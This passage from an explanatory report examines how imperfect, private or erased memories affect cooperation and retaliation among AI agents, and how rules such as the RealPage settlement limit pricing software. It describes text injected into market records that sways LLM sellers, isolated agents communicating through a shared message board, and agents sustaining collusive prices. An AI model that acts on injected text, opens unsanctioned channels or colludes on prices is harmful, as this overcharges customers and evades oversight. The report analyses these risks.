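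Contracts and mediators worked well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Mediators did less well at first because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a suitable mediator. Once selection had made those models less common, mediators performed as well as contracts.

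A contract can raise the group's total and still leave one member worse off. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, because it collected payments from others. Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, though its payoff varied widely between runs.

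Each arrangement also operated under ideal conditions. Contracts always paid out, mediators kept to their plans, records were accurate and agents could not change names. The same models would therefore probably score lower with public records like the ERC-8004 registries, where a false review costs a few cents at most. Contracts would also do worse if the parties disputed what had happened or could not collect what they were owed.

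Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same methods could support collusion. If C is a high price and D a low one, the mediator's table describes two shops that can let a shared service set their prices. The service charges the high price for both if both sign up, and the low price for a shop that signs up alone. Neither shop would need a record of the other's past prices.

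## When memories are noisy, private or altered

Two agents can each keep a complete record of their dealings and still disagree about what happened. One may have misread a message, or its software may have summarised the exchange differently. Retaliation then looks justified to one side and unprovoked to the other. *CoopEval* gave every agent accurate records, so it could not show how well cooperation survives such disagreements.

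### One misread move

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating in the slot game, and A misreads B's move in round 1 as a defection. The table shows the moves that follow, A's first, for this pair and for two players using win-stay, lose-shift after the same mistake.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A misreads B's move) | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C |
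| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players keep alternating until another misreading, which either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If misreadings continue, however rarely, and are equally likely in both directions, each of the four possible outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds in the long run. The players then average 1.5 a round instead of 2.

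*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares three remedies: generosity, contrition and "win-stay, lose-shift". A generous player sometimes cooperates after a defection. By Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, a player in the slot game can do this up to half the time without inviting exploitation. At that limit, each retaliation has an even chance of being the last, and a misreading causes one defection on average.

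A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn. This ends a feud quickly if both players know who made the mistake. It doesn't help in the example above, because A doesn't know that it misread B's move, so it regards its own defection as a fair punishment and B's reply as a new offence. The paper studies errors in carrying out a move. It finds that generosity is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition is even more effective against players that have.

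Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly, but its single round of punishment is too mild to deter an impatient player from cheating. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a rule that remembers two rounds and avoids this weakness. If both players use the rule and A defects by accident, the outcomes are DC, DD, CD and then CC again. In the third round A cooperates while B defects, so each earns 4 over the three rounds instead of 6. A would therefore gain nothing by defecting deliberately.

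Forgiving rules also do well in evolutionary models. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) models competition under noise among all strategies with one or two internal states. Populations settled on permanent defection, on grim trigger, or on a cooperative mixture dominated by a forgiving strategy.

People seem to adjust to noise by remembering more. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random and told only the player who had made it. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in games without errors. About 65 per cent used strategies that depended on more than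 the previous round, compared with 28 per cent without errors. Many waited for a second defection before retaliating, which requires this longer memory.

A small test with language models produced a similar sequence of offence, retaliation and repair. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two firms choose how much to produce. Their joint profit is highest at 3.75 units each, and the one-round equilibrium is 5 each. When the experimenters forced one firm up to 5.625 units, the other produced 5. This retaliation was mild, since the most profitable reply would have been about 4.7. When the experimenters then forced the first firm down to 2.5, that one concession was enough for the other to return to 3.75.

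### When neither player knows what the other has seen

Private records cause trouble even before anyone makes a mistake, because a player about to punish must consider whether the other player expects it. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, start from a game in which all players see the same noisy signal, then give each player a private version that almost always matches the others'. Each player applies the original strategy to its own signals, which put it in a private state such as "cooperate" or "punish". The strategy remains an equilibrium if players strictly preferred to follow it in the original game and are always nearly certain that the others are in the same state.

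When players' records differ little enough, bounded recall, in which players respond only to a fixed number of recent rounds, guarantees that each can be confident the other is responding to the same history. Suppose two players' records of any given round differ with probability 0.1 per cent, whatever the signal. Their records of the last ten rounds agree with a probability of about 99 per cent, but their records of the last 1,000 rounds agree with a probability of only 37 per cent.

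Grim trigger offers no such assurance. A shop using it might see signs of a price cut in week 3 and charge a low price from then on. If its sales remain better than they would be in a price war, it may conclude that its rival never saw those signs and is still charging the high price, and it may prefer to abandon the punishment. Mailath and Morris report versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which grim trigger stops being an equilibrium however slight the differences between private signals. They prove a similar failure for a broad class of strategies in which early signals can affect behaviour forever, provided that private signals vary enough in what they reveal about the other players' signals.

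A single shared bit can sustain turn-taking in the slot game when a transcript with the same simple rule cannot, but it can fail if each player keeps its own copy of the bit. If A takes its turn and cooperates, and B misreads the move as a defection, A's note will show that it is B's turn while B's note shows that it is still A's. Both then defect, each waiting for the other, and neither note changes until another misreading happens to make them match again.

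In the earlier example of a 23-round cycle with 24 rounds of recall, a misreading would also lead to mutual defection. But the disputed round would eventually drop out of both players' records. Once both records contained only DD, the players would restart the cycle together. Forgetting can therefore resolve a disagreement that would persist in a carefully maintained note.

### Folk theorems for imperfect records

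Mailath and Olszewski show that players with bounded recall can gain this protection without giving up many outcomes. In their strategies for players who observe each other perfectly, almost every deviation that matters lowers the deviator's total payoff by at least a fixed amount, however patient the deviator is. A small enough chance that the records disagree cannot make such a deviation worthwhile. In the 2011 version of their paper, they therefore conclude that the same behaviour remains an equilibrium under private monitoring, provided that the monitoring is nearly perfect and the players' signals are highly correlated.

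*How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) allows much noisier signals. The players alternate between long phases of ordinary play and shorter communication phases, in which they use their actions to announce how play should continue. They can then forget what led to the announcement.

Honest announcements are hard to obtain because no player wants to report that it is due for the worst treatment. With two players, the solution is to let either player's message send both to a bad outcome. This limits the two-player theorem to payoffs better than those of a stage-game equilibrium, which excludes nothing important in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem also requires a public random device and signals that statistically distinguish all combinations of actions. In the 2006 proof, the required memory length grows without limit as players become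 more patient, whereas Barlo and colleagues' theorem, which assumes perfect observation, requires only a fixed length.

Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota (2005) had given a much more pessimistic example, using a prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals. They considered only strongly symmetric strategies, in which both players do the same thing after every history. For some payoffs and signals, permanent defection was the only possible outcome with any finite length of recall, while unlimited recall allowed some cooperation.

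The restriction to symmetric strategies is severe because it rules out any rule in which an offender cooperates while its victim defects, as in the two-round repair above. In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* (2009), Hörner and Olszewski call the result an artefact of a restriction beyond finite memory. An earlier version of the paper also mentions signal quality as a possible cause. Low total sales, for example, may show that somebody cheated but not who. Cole and Kocherlakota's example is therefore a reason for caution about some simple strategies, but it doesn't show that finite memory rules out cooperation under noise.

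How forgiving a strategy should be depends on whether players make the same mistakes. Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used a computer to check all 5,832 machines with up to three states in a prisoner's dilemma with private signals. When each player usually saw the other's true move, only 11 machines were equilibria over a reasonably wide range of conditions. Only one of these, which returns to cooperation after seeing two defections in a row, did better than grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift was too forgiving. When the players' signals almost always agreed, even if both were wrong, tit-for-tat could be an equilibrium and the machine that waited for two defections could not.

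### Summaries that disagree

Language-model agents can easily end up with different accounts of the same event. The purchasing agent's summary might record that the March parts arrived two weeks late, while the supplier's summary records only that the supplier delivered the order and received payment. The supplier's agent would then treat the purchasing agent's refusal to pay in advance in April as an unprovoked breach. If it responded by delivering late again, the two could begin the same alternating retaliation as the tit-for-tat players.

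No one has tested whether Mailath and Morris's theorem applies to AI agents, so it does not yet show that both agents should use a short transcript. The theorem assumes that disagreements are very rare and that each player knows the other's strategy, but a summary may drop an event quite often, and later summaries will repeat the omission. Experimenters have paired language models whose records differ in length or detail, but they have not established what happens when the records contradict each other.

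Changing the format of an accurate record seems to matter less. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with the history shown as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. For each model, the largest difference in cooperation between formats was between 1 and 14 percentage points. Only GPT-5.2's difference, 6.2 points, was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues' invented rounds of cooperation raised Llama 3.3's cooperation in the trust game by about 90 points. The games and models differ, but the gap suggests that developers should worry more about what a summary leaves out than about its layout.

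### Erasing a record of defections

If a model retaliates because its prompt contains a defection, deleting the defection might restore cooperation. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using four models against an opponent that always defected. After 14 of 20 rounds, they removed the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

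| Change to the record | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 |
| Last 3 rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 |
| Last 7 rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that erasing the evidence deepened the collapse of cooperation, because cooperation fell about as much when the researchers changed nothing. Part of the fall comes from including the opening round in the "before" average. Agents that could see the history all cooperated in that round and almost never in the next, so it raises their average by about 7 points. The figures are also noisy. In the version that removed defections, cooperation fell by 6 points even among the half of the agents that never saw any history and so had none to erase.

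The results show only that these deletions did not restore cooperation. That isn't surprising, since the opponent kept defecting, the shortened records contained nothing but defections, and defecting was the most profitable response.

The experiment's most useful evidence comes from agents that wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the researchers deleted the defections. Their cooperation fell by 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for agents that wrote none. A written conclusion such as "this opponent can't be trusted" could plausibly outlast the evidence for it. But when nobody changed the record, cooperation over time also fell more among agents that wrote reflections (7.8 points) than among those that didn't (2.9 points), and each combination of conditions had only three runs. A better test would delete the record, the reflections or both, and use an opponent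 that is willing to cooperate again.

### Misleading text in a market record

Even when the prices in a record are accurate, the text around them can mislead an agent. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested twelve language models in simulated markets where someone else could alter how market information reached one seller. Some alterations changed the seller's prices considerably, although none gave instructions or changed the market itself. Comments about market conditions had the largest effects.

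With one such comment, average profits in two-seller markets changed by 0.35 to 3.7 times the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Neutral text did not explain the effect, and removing the comments before the model read them eliminated it. Limiting the prices the seller could charge gave only partial protection.

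The effects also spread to rivals, which never saw the altered text but responded to the resulting prices. Such a price looks the same to a rival as a deliberate cut, so if the sellers were using threats to keep prices high, one misleading comment could start a price war. This is a conjecture, because Lee and Park measured market outcomes and did not test whether rivals treated the change as a breach.

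### Resets and successors

A reset, deliberate or accidental, erases the record of past play. Suppose two grim-trigger players in the slot game know that, after each round, there is a probability ρ that a reset will erase past defections and return both to cooperation. A defector still gains 1 now, but then loses 1 per round only until a reset. The threat of punishment deters defection if δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, this holds for any reset probability up to about 44 per cent. Occasional resets have the same effect on deterrence as a little impatience, and they also end retaliation that began with a mistake.

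A reset on a known date is much more damaging, because it has the same effect as a known last round. If a firm announces that it will replace its agent on 1 June and discard the old agent's notes, its partners have a reason to cheat in May.

Keeping the notes solves only part of this problem, because a strategy consists of a record and a rule for responding to it, and the rule depends largely on the model. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual defection and GPT-4o never did. If one replaced the other and read an accurate note that both sides had defected last time, it would do the opposite of what its predecessor would have done. In Monoli and colleagues' erasure experiment, the four models' cooperation rates before any change to the record also varied widely, from 4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 46 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

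Notes can also contain the rule for how to respond. "March order 14 days late" leaves the response to the new model, whereas "pay on delivery in April and May, then pay in advance again" specifies it. Fish and colleagues showed that changing a seller's written plan changes its next price, but the effect was modest and the model stayed the same. None of these experiments replaced a model in the middle of a game, so it is untested whether a new model would finish a punishment that its predecessor had started.

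The supplier must also decide whether to hold the old model's conduct against the purchasing firm when the firm installs a new one. That conduct may be a poor guide to how the new model will behave, which is a reason to start afresh. But if the supplier always starts afresh, the firm can escape punishment by changing models, much as a trader can by changing names. Holding the firm responsible for both models preserves the deterrent if the firm cares about the losses and can correct the new model's behaviour.

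## Limiting what agents may remember

Developers and regulators can also withhold or erase records on purpose, usually to prevent collusion or to keep one client's information from another. To punish a cheat, an agent must observe the cheating, keep a record of it, connect the record with the right party and read it before deciding what to do. Each restriction in the table interrupts one of these steps.

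| Restriction | What it prevents | How the history can return |
|---|---|---|
| No storage between sessions | Keeping the record | A posted price, a shared workspace, or a session that runs all year |
| Separate storage for each counterpart | Learning how a party treated others | Public reviews, or staff who compare notes |
| Hiding rivals' past prices | Observing a price cut | A fall in the agent's own sales |
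| Delaying or aggregating data | Responding soon, or to the right party | Patience, or arithmetic in a small market |
| Fixed deletion dates | Keeping the record long enough | A newer note that repeats the old one |
| Logs closed to agents | Reading the record | An operator who reads the log and changes the agent's instructions |

Without storage between sessions, the purchasing agent can't punish its supplier in April for a late delivery in March or check the supplier's claim that it has always been punctual. The same restriction has little effect on a pricing agent that can read a rival's current price. Agents may also find channels that nobody intended to give them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a shared message board.

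In the experiments described earlier, hiding rivals' prices brought some Q-learners close to the competitive price. But learners without memory can reach high prices too, so restricting memory may remove every threat of punishment and still leave prices high.

### Delay, aggregation and deletion

Suppose each player in the slot game learns of the other's moves n rounds late and can't work them out sooner from its own results. A player who cheats gains 1 in each of the n rounds before grim trigger responds and loses 1 in every round after that. The threat deters cheating if δⁿ ≥ 1/2. When n = 1, this is the ordinary threshold, δ ≥ 1/2.

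With monthly rounds and a delay of 12 months, δ must be at least about 0.944 for the threat to deter cheating. A firm that discounts the future only for interest, at 10 per cent a year, has a monthly δ of about 0.992, so the threat would still deter it with a delay of seven years. In unsettled markets, a shorter delay can make cheating worthwhile. If there is also a 6 per cent chance each month that the rivalry will end, 12 months is enough.

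Aggregation hides individual actions better in larger groups. If a seller charged $10 and the average for it and its only rival was $9, it can work out that the rival charged $8. If nine of ten sellers charge $10 and the tenth charges $8, the average is $9.80. The nine can tell that someone cut prices, but not who. They could still punish the cheat by all cutting their prices, at a cost to themselves.

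If rounds are monthly, a rule that deletes each entry after 12 months still lets an agent remember the last 12 rounds. That is enough for many punishments, including the permanent punishment in grim trigger. Deleting everything on one announced date is more disruptive, like the announced reset described earlier. Either rule fails if the agent is allowed to write a new note saying that a supplier was late last year.

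### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used landlords' confidential data to advise their rivals and had features that aligned competitors' rents. The case concerned a shared source of data and advice rather than separate algorithms that punish each other, but the settlement contains detailed limits on the data that pricing software may use. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for data used to generate a rent and data RealPage uses to train the underlying models.

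| Data about rival landlords | Generating a rent | Training the models |
|---|---|---|
| Public, such as advertised rents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Non-public, collected by RealPage | Banned, with two exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Entered by a landlord | Not banned for that landlord's own rents | Banned |

One exception allows data from outside a property's metropolitan area to be used if the property has less than two years of its own history. The other covers surveys from before 30 September 2024. The age limit applies only to training. RealPage's pricing software may not disclose one owner's confidential data to another, however old or aggregated the data are, except for those surveys.

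The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months was chosen because it is the most common lease length, and only about 7 per cent of leases are longer. RealPage can treat lease data as inactive once they are 16 months old. Its three existing models also may not use rivals' confidential data to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models may not use them to distinguish any areas within the country.

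These terms make a landlord's private discounts harder to detect, but they do not hide advertised rents, so neighbouring landlords' software can still detect open undercutting.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) identifies other ways the limits could fail. In a market with a few large landlords, one could collect its rivals' plans and type them into the software. The institute says RealPage could also use such data in training, but the judgment forbids this. RealPage could also combine year-old confidential data with current local figures from public sources such as the property site Zillow.

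The institute's most serious objection is that a shared pricing rule may work without confidential data. RealPage could recommend a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. Each could then safely raise its rents by 10 per cent, expecting the others to have received similar advice. The settlement makes it easier for landlords to reject recommendations, for example by barring RealPage from rewarding them for accepting and by requiring the same daily limits on price increases and decreases. But a recommendation can still influence a landlord who doesn't follow it exactly.

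The restrictions could also harm renters. The institute cites evidence that when predicted demand is low, rents fall faster where many landlords use pricing software. Models trained on old, statewide data would probably take longer to detect a local fall in demand.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment is due to last seven years from its entry, though the government can end it after four. RealPage has argued that the deal leaves nothing to decide in the claims several states brought alongside the federal ones. The states dispute this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate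 case brought by renters.

A related settlement shows how a regulator can require separate storage. Willow Bridge, a property manager that the government also sued, works for many owners and has its own pricing software. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the company, filed in July, bars that software from pooling confidential data from properties with different owners, either to generate rents or to train its models. The software also may not use other companies' confidential data, however old. But Willow Bridge may instead license any product that meets the RealPage terms, including one trained on rivals' year-old data.

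### State laws

California's AB 325, in effect since 1 January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms". The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes these as methods used by two or more parties that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It separately prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a price that the algorithm recommends.

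The law firm Perkins Coie points out that California's law has no exemption for public data, so it could cover a shared service that uses only posted prices. The law does not appear to cover an algorithm that only one company uses. It would probably not apply if two shops each developed their own program and the programs learned to punish each other's price cuts, as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did.

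New York's law, S7882, covers only rental housing. According to DLA Piper (2026), it applies to software that performs a coordinating function and, like California's law, does not distinguish between public and non-public data. By contrast, a bill in the US Congress would have banned pricing algorithms that use, or were trained on, competitors' non-public data. The bill's sponsors introduced it twice without success, according to Mondaq.

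Two critics, Terziev and Gulker (2026), argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that fragmented and vague laws leave companies unsure how to operate without risking penalties. This uncertainty could be costly for a developer whose agent works in several states, because a price record acceptable in one state may create legal risk in another.

### Prohibiting the strategy instead of the record

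*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) proposes a law that would apply to the two separate shops. It defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping to a supracompetitive outcome and punish them for departing from it. US courts do not prohibit this conduct unless the firms agreed to it, and in practice proving an agreement almost always requires evidence that they communicated. Programs that learn to punish each other through prices alone would therefore probably break no law.

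Courts adopted this approach partly because they can't observe a manager's strategy and would have to infer it from prices. Harrington argues that a program's strategy is observable in principle. The law could therefore ban certain pricing algorithms outright, and investigators could identify them by reading the code or testing it on different price histories.

In Harrington's simplest example, two firms choose between a high and a low price, and the law bans any algorithm whose price depends on the rival's past prices. Harrington does not recommend such a broad ban in practice, because past prices also help a seller estimate demand. The aim is to prohibit sellers from using past prices to influence what the rival will charge next.

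For this to work, a test must flag collusive algorithms much more often than competitive ones. If one algorithm in 20 is collusive, and the test flags 90 per cent of collusive algorithms and 10 per cent of competitive ones, about two thirds of those flagged will still be competitive. Harrington is cautiously optimistic that a good test exists, because the features that make pricing software efficient, such as quick responses to demand, seem different from those that sustain collusion.

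Later experiments suggest the distinction is harder to draw. A tester would have to subtract a seller's most profitable reply to a price cut, as Arslan and colleagues did, and count only the rest as punishment. Even then, a memoryless algorithm that charges a high price whatever its rival does would pass the test.

Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that no new law is needed because existing antitrust law can reach tacit collusion by algorithms. In tacit collusion, companies coordinate by watching and matching each other's prices, and Sethi argues that the reasons for tolerating this do not apply when algorithms do it.

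### Records that only auditors can read

A memory restriction might destroy the evidence that Harrington's second method requires. To find out whether a language-model seller was punishing a rival, an investigator could restore the seller's prompt, notes and price table from the day in question, change only the rival's price, and have the same model decide again many times. Fish and colleagues used a similar method when they rewrote sellers' notes. If the developer has deleted the notes, the investigator can only guess what the seller was responding to.

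A log that auditors can read but agents cannot avoids this problem. The RealPage settlement includes an arrangement of this kind, in which a monitor appointed for three years can inspect the software's code and documents showing how RealPage trains its models and generates rents. If RealPage also settles with the states in the case, it must preserve all material relating to the claims, which could include data its software is no longer allowed to use.

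The European Union's AI Act (2024) also requires logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The rules do not require the agent itself to have access to the logs. The high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not pricing in general, so most agents that set shop prices or make purchases fall outside it. Even when the rules apply, a company that keeps logs for only the minimum period may no longer have the relevant ones if an investigation begins a year after the events.

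Such a log delays punishment but doesn't always prevent it, since a manager can read it and tell the agent how to respond. A shop manager could, for example, read a log of rivals' price cuts and order the retaliation that the restriction was meant to prevent.

### What a restriction costs

Suppose two delivery companies swap slots but also compete for customers, and their assistants keep notes on each other. One note records that the other company took a slot on Monday without giving one back. Another records that the other company cut its prices on Wednesday, and includes a recommendation to match the cut until Friday. The first note protects a useful exchange and the second may help keep prices high, so an investigator would want to see both.

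The best argument for restricting memory is that no agent, however capable, can respond to information it never receives. It is much easier for inspectors to check whether an agent receives a certain kind of data than to predict how it would respond to a price cut that has never happened. Restrictions can also take effect before customers have overpaid, and under Harrington's reading of the law there may be no remedy afterwards.

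The best argument for keeping memory is that restrictions tend to damage useful cooperation more than they damage cartels. Competing sellers often post their prices, so they can reconstruct much of their history without a private record. A late delivery may be known only to the buyer and the supplier, and if the buyer's agent loses its note, public market data can't replace it. A contract can replace the record when a third party can verify what happened, as with a delivery date, but it is less useful for things like the care a supplier takes over an unusual order. Sellers also use rivals' prices to compete, because undercutting a rival is hard without seeing its price.

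The case for limiting memory is stronger for rivals' confidential data than for an agent's records of its own dealings. A landlord's software doesn't need rivals' confidential leases to deal honestly with tenants, so restricting them does relatively little harm, apart from slowing responses to local demand. Banning an agent's records of its own suppliers would do much more harm, and would do little to stop sellers from watching each other's posted prices.

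The two delivery companies are a harder case because they are both rivals and trading partners. Each company could use one agent to swap slots and keep a full record of the other company's conduct, and a second agent to set prices without access to that record. The separation would fail if the two agents shared a workspace or a manager passed information between them. Even if the separation held, the pricing agent would see Wednesday's price cut on the other company's website.
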